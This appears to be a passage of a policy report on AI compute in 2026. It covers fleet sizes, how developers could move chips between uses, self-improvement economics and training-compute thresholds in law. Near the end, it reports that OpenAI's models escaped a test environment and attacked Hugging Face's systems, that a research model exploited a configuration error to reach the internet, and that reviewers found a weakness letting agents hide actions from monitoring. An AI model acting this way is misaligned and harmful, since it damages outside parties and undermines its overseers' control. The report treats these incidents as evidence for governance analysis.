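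Federal rules may also change. In June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to explain or reform their rules for connecting large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need and to reduce their consumption during peak demand. Paying can settle who bears the cost, but the utility still has to build the lines.

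The table lists the dated examples. They record what happened at different companies in different years, so they are not forecasts for the next project.

| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rent a site that is already running | under 4 weeks from announcement to assumed use | Axios, Epoch AI |
| Rent chips that the owner still has to install | almost 4 months from disclosure to deadline | Cape Fear Advisors |
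| Convert a factory and start the first 100,000 H100e | 131 days in 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Buy most of a large developer's capacity | 12–18 months ahead | Tom's Hardware |
| Obtain large gas generators | ordered about 2 years before Anthropic took over the purchase | Stan |
| Get approval to connect in Texas | on hold for almost 4 months by 28 November 2026 | National Law Review |
| Put a chip to work after its sale | about 6 weeks to 6 months | Epoch AI |

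### Capital spending in 2026

Companies are spending heavily to overcome these delays. Alphabet expected capital expenditures of up to $200 billion in 2026, much of it for AI. The five hyperscalers together spent $230 billion in the third quarter.

SpaceX is smaller, but its AI division spent $16.44 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, more than twice its revenue of $7.56 billion, according to Tesla Mag. SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, told investors in October that new computing equipment was paying for itself in less than a year at current prices. Google's rent comes to about $100,000 per chip per year, so the claim holds for that contract if each chip costs less than that to buy, house and run. The return would be much worse if rents fell or the customer left on 90 days' notice.

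Adding Anthropic's $900.9 billion to the hyperscalers' spending would count the same chips twice. When Amazon builds a data centre for Anthropic, the cost appears in Amazon's capital expenditure, and Anthropic repays it through rent over the following years.

### Who is waiting for what

Money is not the main limit for the largest developers. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and raised about $81 billion more when it went public in November. Brown has blamed the lack of computing capacity on a shortage of power and labour. Anthropic now considers 200 MW sites, which are smaller than it originally wanted, and is even open to 50 MW sites that could be powered partly by batteries and gas. With Blackwell chips, a 50 MW site can run about 60,000 H100e, which is enough to serve many customers but small for a frontier training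 run.

SpaceX expected to have 2.5 to 3 GW of capacity by the end of 2026, and Musk said he would be surprised if it had less than 13 GW a year later. He named power, cooling and electrical equipment as the constraints on this expansion. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had about 70,000 H100e that it could not yet power, which is further evidence that a lack of electricity was delaying the use of finished chips.

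Chips may also be in short supply. Anthropic lists possible shortages of chips and data-centre equipment among the risks to its business. A company with spare power but no chips on order would probably have to wait behind larger buyers. The rise in H100 rental prices also suggests that powered, working chips are scarce, whichever part of the supply chain is responsible.

For start-ups, the obstacle is often finding a suitable rental contract. A company that needs 120 GPUs for two months would add little load to the grid, but it may not find an owner willing to rent so few chips for so short a time.

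## Whether the largest holders can move faster than rivals

A company with a great deal of compute might be able to turn much of it to a new project before its rivals can respond. For this to give it a lasting advantage, four premises have to be true:

1. The largest holders have more capacity to redirect than their rivals.
2. Much of that capacity is under their operational control and suits the new task.
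3. They can switch it before rivals can free, rent or build as much.
4. The head start becomes an advantage that lasts.

Public estimates are good enough to rank the fleets by size, but they are much less useful for judging how many chips a company could spare or how much research it would get from them.

### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could free

A developer with more compute can start a project of a given size while displacing a smaller share of its other work. At the end of 2025 Google ran about 2.3 million H100e for its own purposes, compared with 1.74 million for OpenAI and 1.19 million for Anthropic. To give a new project 150,000 H100e, Google would have to free 6.5% of its capacity, OpenAI 8.6%, Anthropic 12.6% and SpaceXAI 24%.

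These percentages don't account for some of Google's chips being harder to free than others. Google's total of 2.3 million H100e already excludes the chips that serve outside cloud customers, but about 730,000 H100e of that total run search, advertising, maps and other products unrelated to DeepMind. Epoch AI has no direct data on how much compute Google's advertising needs, so it compares Google with Meta, whose advertising business is similar in size and brings in over $200 billion a year.

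Meta ran about 0.8 million H100e outside its AI laboratory. If those chips accounted for only a tenth of its advertising revenue (an invented share), each H100e would earn about $25,000 a year, or $2.85 an hour, not far below the $3.30 that Anthropic first paid SpaceX. Meta would presumably move its least useful chips first, so moving the first few thousand would cost it much less per chip than this average.

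Google's rental of 110,000 chips from SpaceX also suggests that it has little spare capacity.

Google's lead over OpenAI nearly disappears when only R&D compute is counted, but Anthropic probably remains behind both. OpenAI had about 900,000 H100e for R&D at the end of 2025. If half of Alphabet's spending on shared AI research went to compute, it would pay for roughly 1 million H100e at DeepMind, given the low cost of Google's own TPUs. Epoch AI considers this estimate weak evidence.

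| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e running for its own purposes, end of 2025 | 2.3 million | 1.74 million | 1.19 million |
| Owned or rented | mostly owned | almost all rented | almost all rented |
| Part used for R&D on frontier models | about 1 million | about 900,000 | 600,000 or more |
| Other uses | Gemini users, search, advertising, maps | ChatGPT users, business customers | Claude customers |

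The figure for Anthropic assumes that R&D received at least half of the company's compute, just as it received at least half of its spending. By the first half of 2026 the share was at least 66%. A developer that gives two-thirds of its compute to research can match the research compute of one that gives half, even if its fleet is only three-quarters the size. Anthropic has no advertising or cloud business to protect, and this focus makes up for much of the difference in size.

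Google could argue that its management is free to change how the company divides its compute. In 2023 its leaders saw ChatGPT as an existential threat to the search business, and Epoch AI thinks Google owns enough compute to give DeepMind at least as much as OpenAI has. But Google had not clearly done so by the end of 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI thought DeepMind seemed to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic in agentic coding. It is well established that the largest holders have more chips than their rivals, but whether they are willing to reallocate more chips depends on internal priorities that none of them publishes.

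### Who controls the chips, and what moving them costs

OpenAI and Anthropic can redirect most of their compute without owning it, because their contracts generally let them decide what the rented chips run. The chips on which Microsoft serves OpenAI's models are an exception, but the fleet figures above exclude them.

Owners have a different advantage, which matters over years. Google can plan its sites, networks and chips together, and has already trained large models across several data centres, whereas a tenant has to use what its landlord built. Google's fleet is therefore probably more useful for a single large training run than a rented fleet of the same rated size. Who designed the site matters much less for work that consists of running models, such as producing reinforcement-learning data.

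The need for revenue limits how far a developer can use this control. Based on its accounts for the first half of 2026, Anthropic could free a tenth of its compute by cutting the capacity that serves paying customers by 38%. If sales fell in proportion, it would lose about $6 billion in revenue over six months. Taking the same amount of compute from training, research and internal use would reduce the capacity for those uses by about 15%, with no immediate loss of sales.

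A developer would therefore normally start a new project by taking compute from its other research. This is quick, but it doesn't increase total R&D, and a company wants to give up only so many experiments.

Lost sales would not have stopped Anthropic from pursuing a project it considered important enough. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to the newsletter thezvi, which reviewed the company's prospectus. Customers who moved to a competitor and stayed there would be a more lasting loss. Google's cash flow gives it similar freedom, but its managers would also have to disappoint advertisers or break promises to cloud customers.

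There is thus good evidence that all three companies control their R&D compute. How much capacity each could take from customers depends on service guarantees and minimum commitments, most of which are secret.

### How quickly a rival could respond

Large developers have similar schedulers, and nothing public suggests that Google can stop one job and start another much faster than Anthropic can. If a large holder gains a lead, it is because it can release more chips and its rivals need time to obtain enough to match it. In the earlier example with two developers, the lead lasted about four months if the smaller one could rent chips and indefinitely if it couldn't.

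Rivals can sometimes rent quickly, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. But SpaceX no longer needed that site for its main training work, and Anthropic's request to Meta failed. With rental prices rising, a developer that suddenly needs 150,000 H100e can't count on finding another owner with that much compute to spare.

An owner can also deliberately deny compute to a competitor. SpaceX will be able to end its agreements with Anthropic in 2027 on 90 days' notice, and Anthropic could then lose several hundred thousand chips just when it needed them. Google is less free to do this because its contract with Anthropic runs until 2033. Google and Amazon will also both hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, so cutting it off would damage their own investments.

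A compute owner's refusal also matters less as the number of owners grows. By autumn 2026 Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $86 billion on Nvidia chips rented from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, according to thezvi. Those contracts don't help in an emergency, because much of the capacity will arrive over several years, but they make it harder for any one owner to hold Anthropic back for long.

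A rival can also draw on chips it has already ordered. A fleet that triples in a year grows by nearly 10% a month. At that rate, a developer of Anthropic's size at the end of 2025 would receive 150,000 H100e in under six weeks, and it could give all of them to the project without reassigning any chips already in use. The larger developer also receives new chips, so the smaller one has to devote a larger share of its deliveries to the project to catch up. It may be willing to do that if it considers the project decisive.

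The largest holders can therefore plausibly stay ahead for weeks or a few months. A longer lead would require that rivals can find no compute to rent and have no large deliveries due. The second condition is hard to check because delivery schedules are rarely public.

### OpenAI's memo to investors

In April 2026 OpenAI argued in a memo to investors that compute gave it an advantage. Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model it offered only to selected partners, shortly before. According to Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*, which retells a Bloomberg report, OpenAI put its capacity at 1.9 GW in 2025 and Anthropic's at 1.4 GW, and called its expansion "materially ahead and widening". OpenAI expected to have a low double-digit number of gigawatts in 2027, when it estimated Anthropic would reach 7 to 8 GW, and about 30 GW by 2030.

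These forecasts imply that the gap would grow from 0.5 GW to at least 2 GW if OpenAI reached 10 GW and Anthropic 8 GW. But the ratio between the two fleets would fall from 1.36 to 1.25. With Anthropic at 8 GW, OpenAI would need almost 11 GW for the ratio to widen. The ratio is the better guide to a race because it determines how much longer the smaller developer needs for the same work.

OpenAI's memo also cited the analyst Ben Thompson to suggest that a lack of compute had influenced the limited release of Mythos. Anthropic had given safety as the reason. Both may have played a part, since Anthropic's service was failing often that spring.

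Events soon counted against OpenAI's prediction. The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic* reports that Anthropic signed a long-term deal with Google and Broadcom in the same week, while OpenAI paused a data-centre project in Britain because of energy costs and regulation. A month later, Anthropic announced the lease of Colossus 1. That lease alone covers 300 MW, about 60% of the gap OpenAI had claimed for the end of 2025.

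By May, some outside forecasters expected both OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW at the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The gap in their compute spending also seems to have narrowed. Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI in 2025, and its spending in the third quarter of 2026 was about 80% of OpenAI's planned quarterly average. OpenAI may have been spending more than that average by then, so the true percentage could be lower.

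Long-term plans are less useful for ranking OpenAI and Anthropic, because the totals mix plans with signed contracts and cover chip purchases over many years. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI raised its compute target by over 40% between February and July. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compared $750 billion for OpenAI with $517 billion for Anthropic in September. Anthropic's commitments then passed $900 billion in November.

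OpenAI's larger fleet did not give it a steady lead in business or in models either. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when it was very short of compute. Growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter. thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to Anthropic's models, several of which customers disliked, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. thezvi judges that Anthropic again had the best model available with Opus 5.5.

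The memo tests the four premises imperfectly, because OpenAI described a larger fleet and not a sudden shift of capacity. But it shows that a rival could reduce a lead of about a third within months by renting compute, even in a tight market.

### Moving inference capacity to AI researchers

Most advantages in the AI industry have been short-lived. Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects that to change. In a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, he argued that AI has strong returns to scale and that winner-take-all dynamics will intensify once AI systems speed up AI research. Another commenter expected competition to continue because companies' models regularly overtake one another.

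The reallocation with the highest stakes is moving chips from serving customers to running AI systems that do AI research. It is technically one of the easiest moves, since both jobs run a trained model. If these systems improve the next model, and that model does better research in turn, a head start of a few months could grow. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" in this way, and the company warns investors that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so.

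*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which accompanies *AI 2027*, is the most detailed public forecast of such a shift. It estimates how a leading company would divide its compute. The next table multiplies Dean's percentages by the size of the fleet.

| Average H100e in the period | 2024 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 0.25 million | 4 million | 7 million | 12 million | 15 million |
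| Serving customers | 0.08 million (33%) | 1.12 million (28%) | 1.40 million (20%) | 2.16 million (18%) | 1.95 million (13%) |
| Research experiments | 0.01 million (4%) | 0.24 million (6%) | 0.98 million (14%) | 3.36 million (28%) | 5.25 million (35%) |
| Running AI researchers | under 0.01 million (1%) | 0.16 million (4%) | 0.42 million (6%) | 0.72 million (6%) | 0.90 million (6%) |

The customers' share falls by more than half, but nearly all of that drop comes from growth in the total number of chips. Customers lose chips only in the last quarter, which Dean labels "racing", and the loss is about 210,000 H100e. Even in this dramatic scenario, new chips supply far more research capacity than reallocation does.

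Dean calls the division of compute a best guess and assumes the scenario's rapid progress in making it, so it can't be evidence for that progress. His estimates of fleet size have been fairly accurate so far. He expected the leading company to average 1 million H100e in 2025, and OpenAI grew from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million that year. His estimates of how the compute would be used were less accurate. He expected 30% to go to serving customers, but OpenAI used about half for that. He also put experiments at only 4% in 2024, whereas Epoch AI later found that they took most of OpenAI's R&D compute. Dean and Epoch AI may distinguish training from experiments differently. But if experiments already have a large share, developers have less room to increase it.

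Dean estimates that in early 2027, 400,000 H100e of specialised inference chips could run 300,000 copies of a large model, each producing 230 tokens a second. At the same ratio, 100,000 H100e would run about 75,000 copies. Ordinary H100s have half as much memory bandwidth per H100e in his model, so 100,000 of them might run nearer 40,000. He gives AI researchers no more than 6% of the fleet because a larger share would leave too little compute for their experiments.

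### Whether experiments hold the researchers back

That shortage is the main objection to the idea that more AI researchers bring much faster progress. AI research is largely empirical, and someone has to run the experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines it with a standard formula from economics:

*Y* = [½ × *K*^*ρ* + ½ × *L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

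Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* the compute for experiments and *L* the amount of research labour, human or artificial, all relative to today. The parameter *ρ* describes how well labour can replace compute. If *ρ* is negative, the second term approaches zero as labour grows without limit, so progress can't exceed 2^(−1/*ρ*) times today's pace unless compute grows.

| *ρ* | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | 10 times the labour, twice the compute | Limit with today's compute |
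|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 times the pace | 32 | 4.5 | none |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 4.2 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2 |

Economists' estimates for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI has used an estimate of −0.4 from a study of American manufacturing to argue that a software-driven acceleration would soon end.

Forethought considers these estimates a poor guide to AI because they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Better algorithms also let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. Forethought thinks it implausible that the pace would be limited to less than ten times today's, given how much brilliant researchers could gain from small experiments and better designs. It estimates that *ρ*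 is between −0.2 and 0.

A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count, and better algorithms don't provide more of those. Forethought answers that training runs grew faster than the supply of chips over the past decade, so the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good argument against a strict limit, but weaker evidence about a future in which research labour grows a thousandfold.

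Direct evidence is scarce. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the relationship with two versions of the formula, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A later review that Whitfill and Wu co-wrote calls the findings inconclusive.

A severe compute bottleneck makes an explosion in progress less likely, but it also makes experimental compute more valuable and the developer with the most of it harder to catch. The debate about explosive progress tends to obscure this second effect. In the table, doubling compute after a tenfold increase in labour raises the pace by 41% if *ρ* is 0 and by 83% if it is −1, where the bottleneck is more severe. If labour can easily replace compute, a rival with fewer chips but better AI researchers is more likely to catch up.

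Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were more chips, rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Davidson and Houlden, in *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, use a lower threshold. They estimate that an explosion would have about a 60% chance of packing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of packing in more than ten. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that training each new generation of models could take months, which would slow a leader however many AI researchers it had.

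### When a lead grows by itself

The length of a lead depends on how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) express this as a product of three numbers: the return to research effort, how much research effort rises when models become more capable, and how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient.

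If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without extra staff or chips. A leader would then pull further ahead of a rival with equal resources. If it is below 1, progress slows as the leader advances, and a follower with equal resources gradually closes the gap in percentage terms.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5. The product of these two values and the proportional increase in research effort per index point exceeds 1 if that increase is more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

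Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, after an improvement of 16 points since early 2025, and ln(4)/16 is 0.087. The product is therefore about 0.56. To reach 1 over the same 16 points, productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to increase as models improve.

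Their model also shows how reallocation would affect the gain per point. If companies spend their R&D budgets efficiently, this gain equals *γ* × *S*, where *S* is the share of R&D spending that goes on running AI researchers and *γ* measures the extent to which better models can substitute for more copies. Older estimates put *γ* between 0.15 and 0.3, so one point on the index is worth 16–35% more inference compute. Even with the higher value, *S* would have to exceed 51% for the product to pass 1.

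Dean's forecast is far from that. In late 2027, his AI researchers use about 7% of the leading company's R&D compute, or 34% if generating synthetic training data is included. With *γ* at 0.3, the gain per point would be between 2% and 10%. Yet in *AI 2027*, research runs thousands of times faster by then. The scenario therefore depends on AI researchers becoming far more useful than the older estimates of *γ* imply, and depends little on how much compute moves to them.

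OpenAI's accounts suggest a similar limit. Its R&D expenses in 2025 were $19 billion, including about $8 billion for compute. If it had used all of that compute to run AI researchers, *S* would have been 42% and the product about 0.8, with no compute left for experiments. On these figures, moving chips would not by itself start a self-sustaining acceleration, though a higher *γ* could change that conclusion.

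Even a product above 1 might not last. Suppose two algorithms each use half of a model's compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Perfecting that one at most doubles overall efficiency. The leader then gets a spurt of progress, and a rival can catch up when it ends.

Some algorithmic gains may also depend on large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the training compute. If *A* is 100 and *T* is 10, capability is 100. Doubling *A* leaves it at 100, while doubling *T* raises it to 400. In that case, a developer that moved its scattered inference chips to AI researchers would find algorithmic improvements it couldn't use, and the owner of the largest training clusters would benefit most.

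Revenue from capable models creates another feedback loop by paying for more chips. A developer that moves compute from customers to research weakens that loop in the hope of strengthening the research loop. With a product of 0.56, this looks like a poor trade unless the project is short or the company has a lot of cash.

The premise that a head start lasts is therefore the least supported of the four, and it rests on numbers that only the developers have. No laboratory publishes the share of its R&D spending that goes on running AI systems as researchers. OpenAI came closest in July 2026, when it reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. If it started at 0.5%, it had reached 50% by July, and if it started at 0.01%, it had reached 1%.

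## How laws and governance proposals count compute

Most laws that mention AI compute count the operations used to train a single model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains that regulating models by their capabilities would be more direct, but governments often learn about those only after training or even after release. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training, so lawmakers use it as a warning sign. They did not intend it to measure how much compute a company holds or how quickly the company can move that compute to another use.

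### What each measure counts

| What the measure counts | Instrument | Figure | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations to train one model | EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Risk assessments and incident reports | In force |
| Operations to train one model | California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Published safety plans and incident reports | In force |
| Operations to train one model | New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Much the same as California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
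| Capacity of one cluster | US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁰ operations a second | Show the government where large training runs are possible | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Chips per country | US AI Diffusion Rule | About 50,000 H100e for many countries | Limit exports of advanced chips | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| Company revenue | Second test in SB 53 | $500 million a year | Keep the heaviest duties for large companies | In force |
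| Chip holdings | Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Every state-of-the-art chip | Trace chips and withhold them from countries without oversight | Proposal |

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. This threshold stays fixed until the EU changes it, while the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Some researchers therefore want the EU to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. Grok 4's training run already used 50 times the current threshold.

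California's SB 53 counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. It also applies a revenue test, so a small company above 10²⁶ operations has lighter duties than OpenAI. Illinois's SB 315 also uses revenue to pick out companies. Revenue is easy to check, but it's a poor stand-in for compute. Google and Meta would exceed the revenue threshold on advertising alone, while a well-funded new developer with many chips and no sales would fall below it.

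The 2023 executive order also covered clusters that could do more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had network links above 100 gigabits a second. Reaching 10²⁰ operations a second takes about 50,500 H100s with 8-bit operations, or about 101,000 with 16-bit ones. A large site can meet this threshold before anyone trains a model there. However, the threshold applies to each site separately, not to a company's total, and a cluster counts the same whether it trains a model, serves customers or stands idle.

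The AI Diffusion Rule measured chips by their rated speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits per operation. An H100 therefore counted as 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Many countries had a cap of 790 million for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100e. Large American cloud companies could get a general permit instead if they kept at least half of their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country outside a group of close allies. These conditions covered a company's whole fleet, but restricted only where the chips were. The Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal two days before companies had to comply.

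Belfield's proposed agreement would give each advanced chip a unique identity and list it in a registry, with random audits to check that the chip is still where its owner says it is. Such a registry could show a company's share of world compute. It would show chips being reallocated between companies only if it also recorded who rents each chip, and it would not show a company moving chips from serving customers to research.

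### A training threshold applied to a fleet

At 40% utilisation, an H100 does about 396 trillion useful 16-bit operations a second. The time to reach a threshold follows from the number of chips:

| Chips on one run | Time to 10²⁵ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 29 days | 292 days |
| 100,000 H100e | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 1.74 million H100e | 4 hours | 40 hours |

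The last row shows OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025, for scale. OpenAI couldn't really use the whole fleet for one training run, because the links between its sites are too slow for conventional training. In a year, the fleet could do about 217 times as many operations as California's threshold.

A company with only 10,000 H100s, less than 0.1% of the compute running worldwide at that time, could also pass 10²⁶ operations within a year. Its model and OpenAI's would have the same status under the operations test. If OpenAI tripled its share of world compute, its legal position would not change.

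The thresholds are just as insensitive to changes in use. Suppose a developer moves 150,000 H100e from customers to research for 60 days. At 40% utilisation, the chips do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times California's threshold. If researchers use them all to train a single model, it passes that threshold on the 20th day. If they run 300 experiments of 10²⁴ operations each, every experiment stays below even the European threshold. In both cases, the same capacity has moved from customers to research.

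A model's training compute total also doesn't show moves in the other direction. Serving customers adds nothing to the total, and neither does running AI systems as researchers, unless their output goes into training a model.

### How inference weakens the thresholds

A model can often give better answers if it generates more text while working on a problem, or makes many attempts and picks the best. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, examines how this affects rules based on training compute. It cites an estimate that using ten times as much inference compute on a task can improve performance as much as using 3 to 10 times as much training compute.

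His example is a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. By the estimate he cites, each tenfold increase in inference is equivalent to 3 to 10 times more training, so a 10,000-fold increase is equivalent to between 81 (3⁴) and 10,000 (10⁴) times more. The model would perform as if trained with between 8 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁸ operations. Even the low end is eight times the EU's threshold, though it is just below California's.

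The range depends on the gains continuing over the full factor of 10,000. Ord warns that they often level off sooner, and that getting past a plateau takes substantial research. But OpenAI's o3 could already use 10,000 times the compute of the company's smallest reasoning model, and a user who cares about a few very hard problems may be willing to pay for that much compute.

This extra inference needs chips. If each task takes 100 times as much compute, the same fleet can handle only 1% as many tasks. A developer with a large fleet can therefore get better results from the same model than one with a small fleet, and it can do so quickly by diverting chips from ordinary requests. Such a reallocation could make a company's AI more capable without adding any training compute.

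*Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) compares the EU, American and British approaches and finds that none of them addresses inference. It lists three other ways to avoid a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and enlarging a model after training. California's law does count later fine-tuning by the developer.

The argument for keeping training-compute thresholds is that extra inference improves strong models too. Ord still expects the most capable systems to be those trained with a great deal of compute, so a threshold would cover most of them. Ansari similarly treats training compute as a useful first filter that other rules have to supplement.

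Regulators could also lower the threshold for models built to use a lot of inference, for example to 10²⁴ operations, and leave it at 10²⁶ for other models. Ord thinks thresholds are practical because they are clear, and that this change would make them less clear. Testing what a model can do with a large amount of inference would be more direct. The EU can already classify a model by its capabilities, and under its code of practice developers should take inference into account. Ord thinks SB 53 does not allow such a change.

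These replies deal fairly well with models on sale, but less well with models that a developer uses only internally. According to Ord, inference that produces training data counts towards the EU threshold, but the duties begin only when the developer puts the model on the European market. Ansari cites a legal analysis under which the act applies to internal use with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out how to apply it there. California asks large developers for summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries could alert the state to a dangerous project, but they need not include the number of chips the project has.

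Ord suggests that this may strengthen the case for regulating whole companies instead of single models. A company-level rule could count the compute a company uses for internal AI research, whichever model does the work.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI paused part of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. It announced both pauses, so they are a good test of whether outsiders can track a large change in how a developer uses its compute.

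In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped some inference in its research clusters, specifically runs where frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold for longer. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller training runs and tests continued, as did other research and work on customer products.

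The big run restarted on 28 August, but OpenAI kept some smaller experimental runs on hold (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)). In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference with its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after this pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public didn't know about the restart until OpenAI announced it three weeks later, on 23 October (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

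Two articles hint at where the freed capacity went in August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports a shift of resources towards safety. 杨, in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, reports that OpenAI moved many researchers and much computing power to monitoring and to alignment research, which tries to make models behave as intended. But 杨 doesn't give the number of chips, and both accounts are probably based on what OpenAI told reporters on the same day.

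OpenAI's statement supports them only in part. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work as it moved research into more secure environments, which indicates the order in which jobs restarted but not their size. It also estimated that its new monitoring uses additional compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, so monitoring 100,000 H100e of inference would take another 20,000 H100e. Some of the freed chips may have gone to monitoring, but OpenAI hasn't said how much inference it monitors.

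The investigation of the attack can't have used much compute. Experts told Fortune that it cost between $4 million and $15 million in compute. At the $3.30 per H100-equivalent hour that Anthropic first paid SpaceX, $15 million would rent OpenAI's end-of-2025 fleet for less than three hours.

The rest of the capacity could have gone to other experiments or to customers, or stood idle. OpenAI rents almost all of its chips on long contracts, so it had an incentive to keep them busy. A large reserve therefore probably didn't sit idle for the whole two weeks, but the incentive doesn't show which work used the chips.

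A training threshold can't reflect such a pause, because operations count equally towards a model's total whether they happen in August or September. OpenAI told the American government in advance that it planned to delay its Astra model, but a White House official said the company did so voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Company accounts would be little better at showing the reallocation. Suppose the paused work had used 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute (an invented figure) and all of that compute went to serving customers for two weeks. Average R&D use over the quarter would fall by only 1.5%. If the chips went to monitoring or other experiments instead, they would still count as R&D and the average wouldn't change.

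To track how the chips are used, an outsider would need weekly figures for each use, starting before the pause and continuing after it. The next table shows what these figures might look like. Every number is invented except the total, which is the size of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

| Use, in H100e | Week before the pause | Week during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on frontier models | 100,000 | 10,000 |
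| Monitoring and safety research | 40,000 | 70,000 |
| Other research | 760,000 | 790,000 |
| Customers | 840,000 | 850,000 |
| Idle | 0 | 20,000 |
| Total | 1,740,000 | 1,740,000 |

The total is the same in both weeks, so a measure of fleet size alone would not show the change. The outsider would also need fixed definitions, because otherwise a company could move work into the safety category by renaming it. And someone independent would have to check the figures against the scheduler's records.

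Outside reviewers have already had some access to OpenAI's systems. In October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found there in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. They were studying security and hadn't verified OpenAI's repairs. But a company that can let reviewers test its monitoring can presumably also let them see a weekly summary of its chip use.

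### Reports from developers

Requiring every large developer to report figures like those in the table is probably the easiest way for a government to make reallocation visible. A scheduler must track which job is on which chip, so the raw records already exist, and summarizing them weekly takes staff time but hardly any chips. Anthropic's disclosure about its safety research shows that a developer can produce such a breakdown when it wants to.

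If weekly reports leaked, competitors could also see when a developer starts a big training run or how short of capacity it is. A regulator could keep recent figures confidential and publish them after a year, but the public would then learn about a reallocation long after it mattered. The regulator could also ask for an immediate report only when a large block of compute changes use, for example 100,000 H100e within a week.

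It is harder to ensure that the reported figures are accurate. Ansari's study of hardware finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own compute figures, without an independent technical way to check them. A developer could label an experiment as customer work or run it through a partner. Belfield proposes that auditors of the largest data centres receive detailed, anonymised usage reports and eventually inspect the sites. He also describes sending cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be running an undeclared job. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is doing, which protects trade secrets but means the method would confirm only the "Idle" row of the table.

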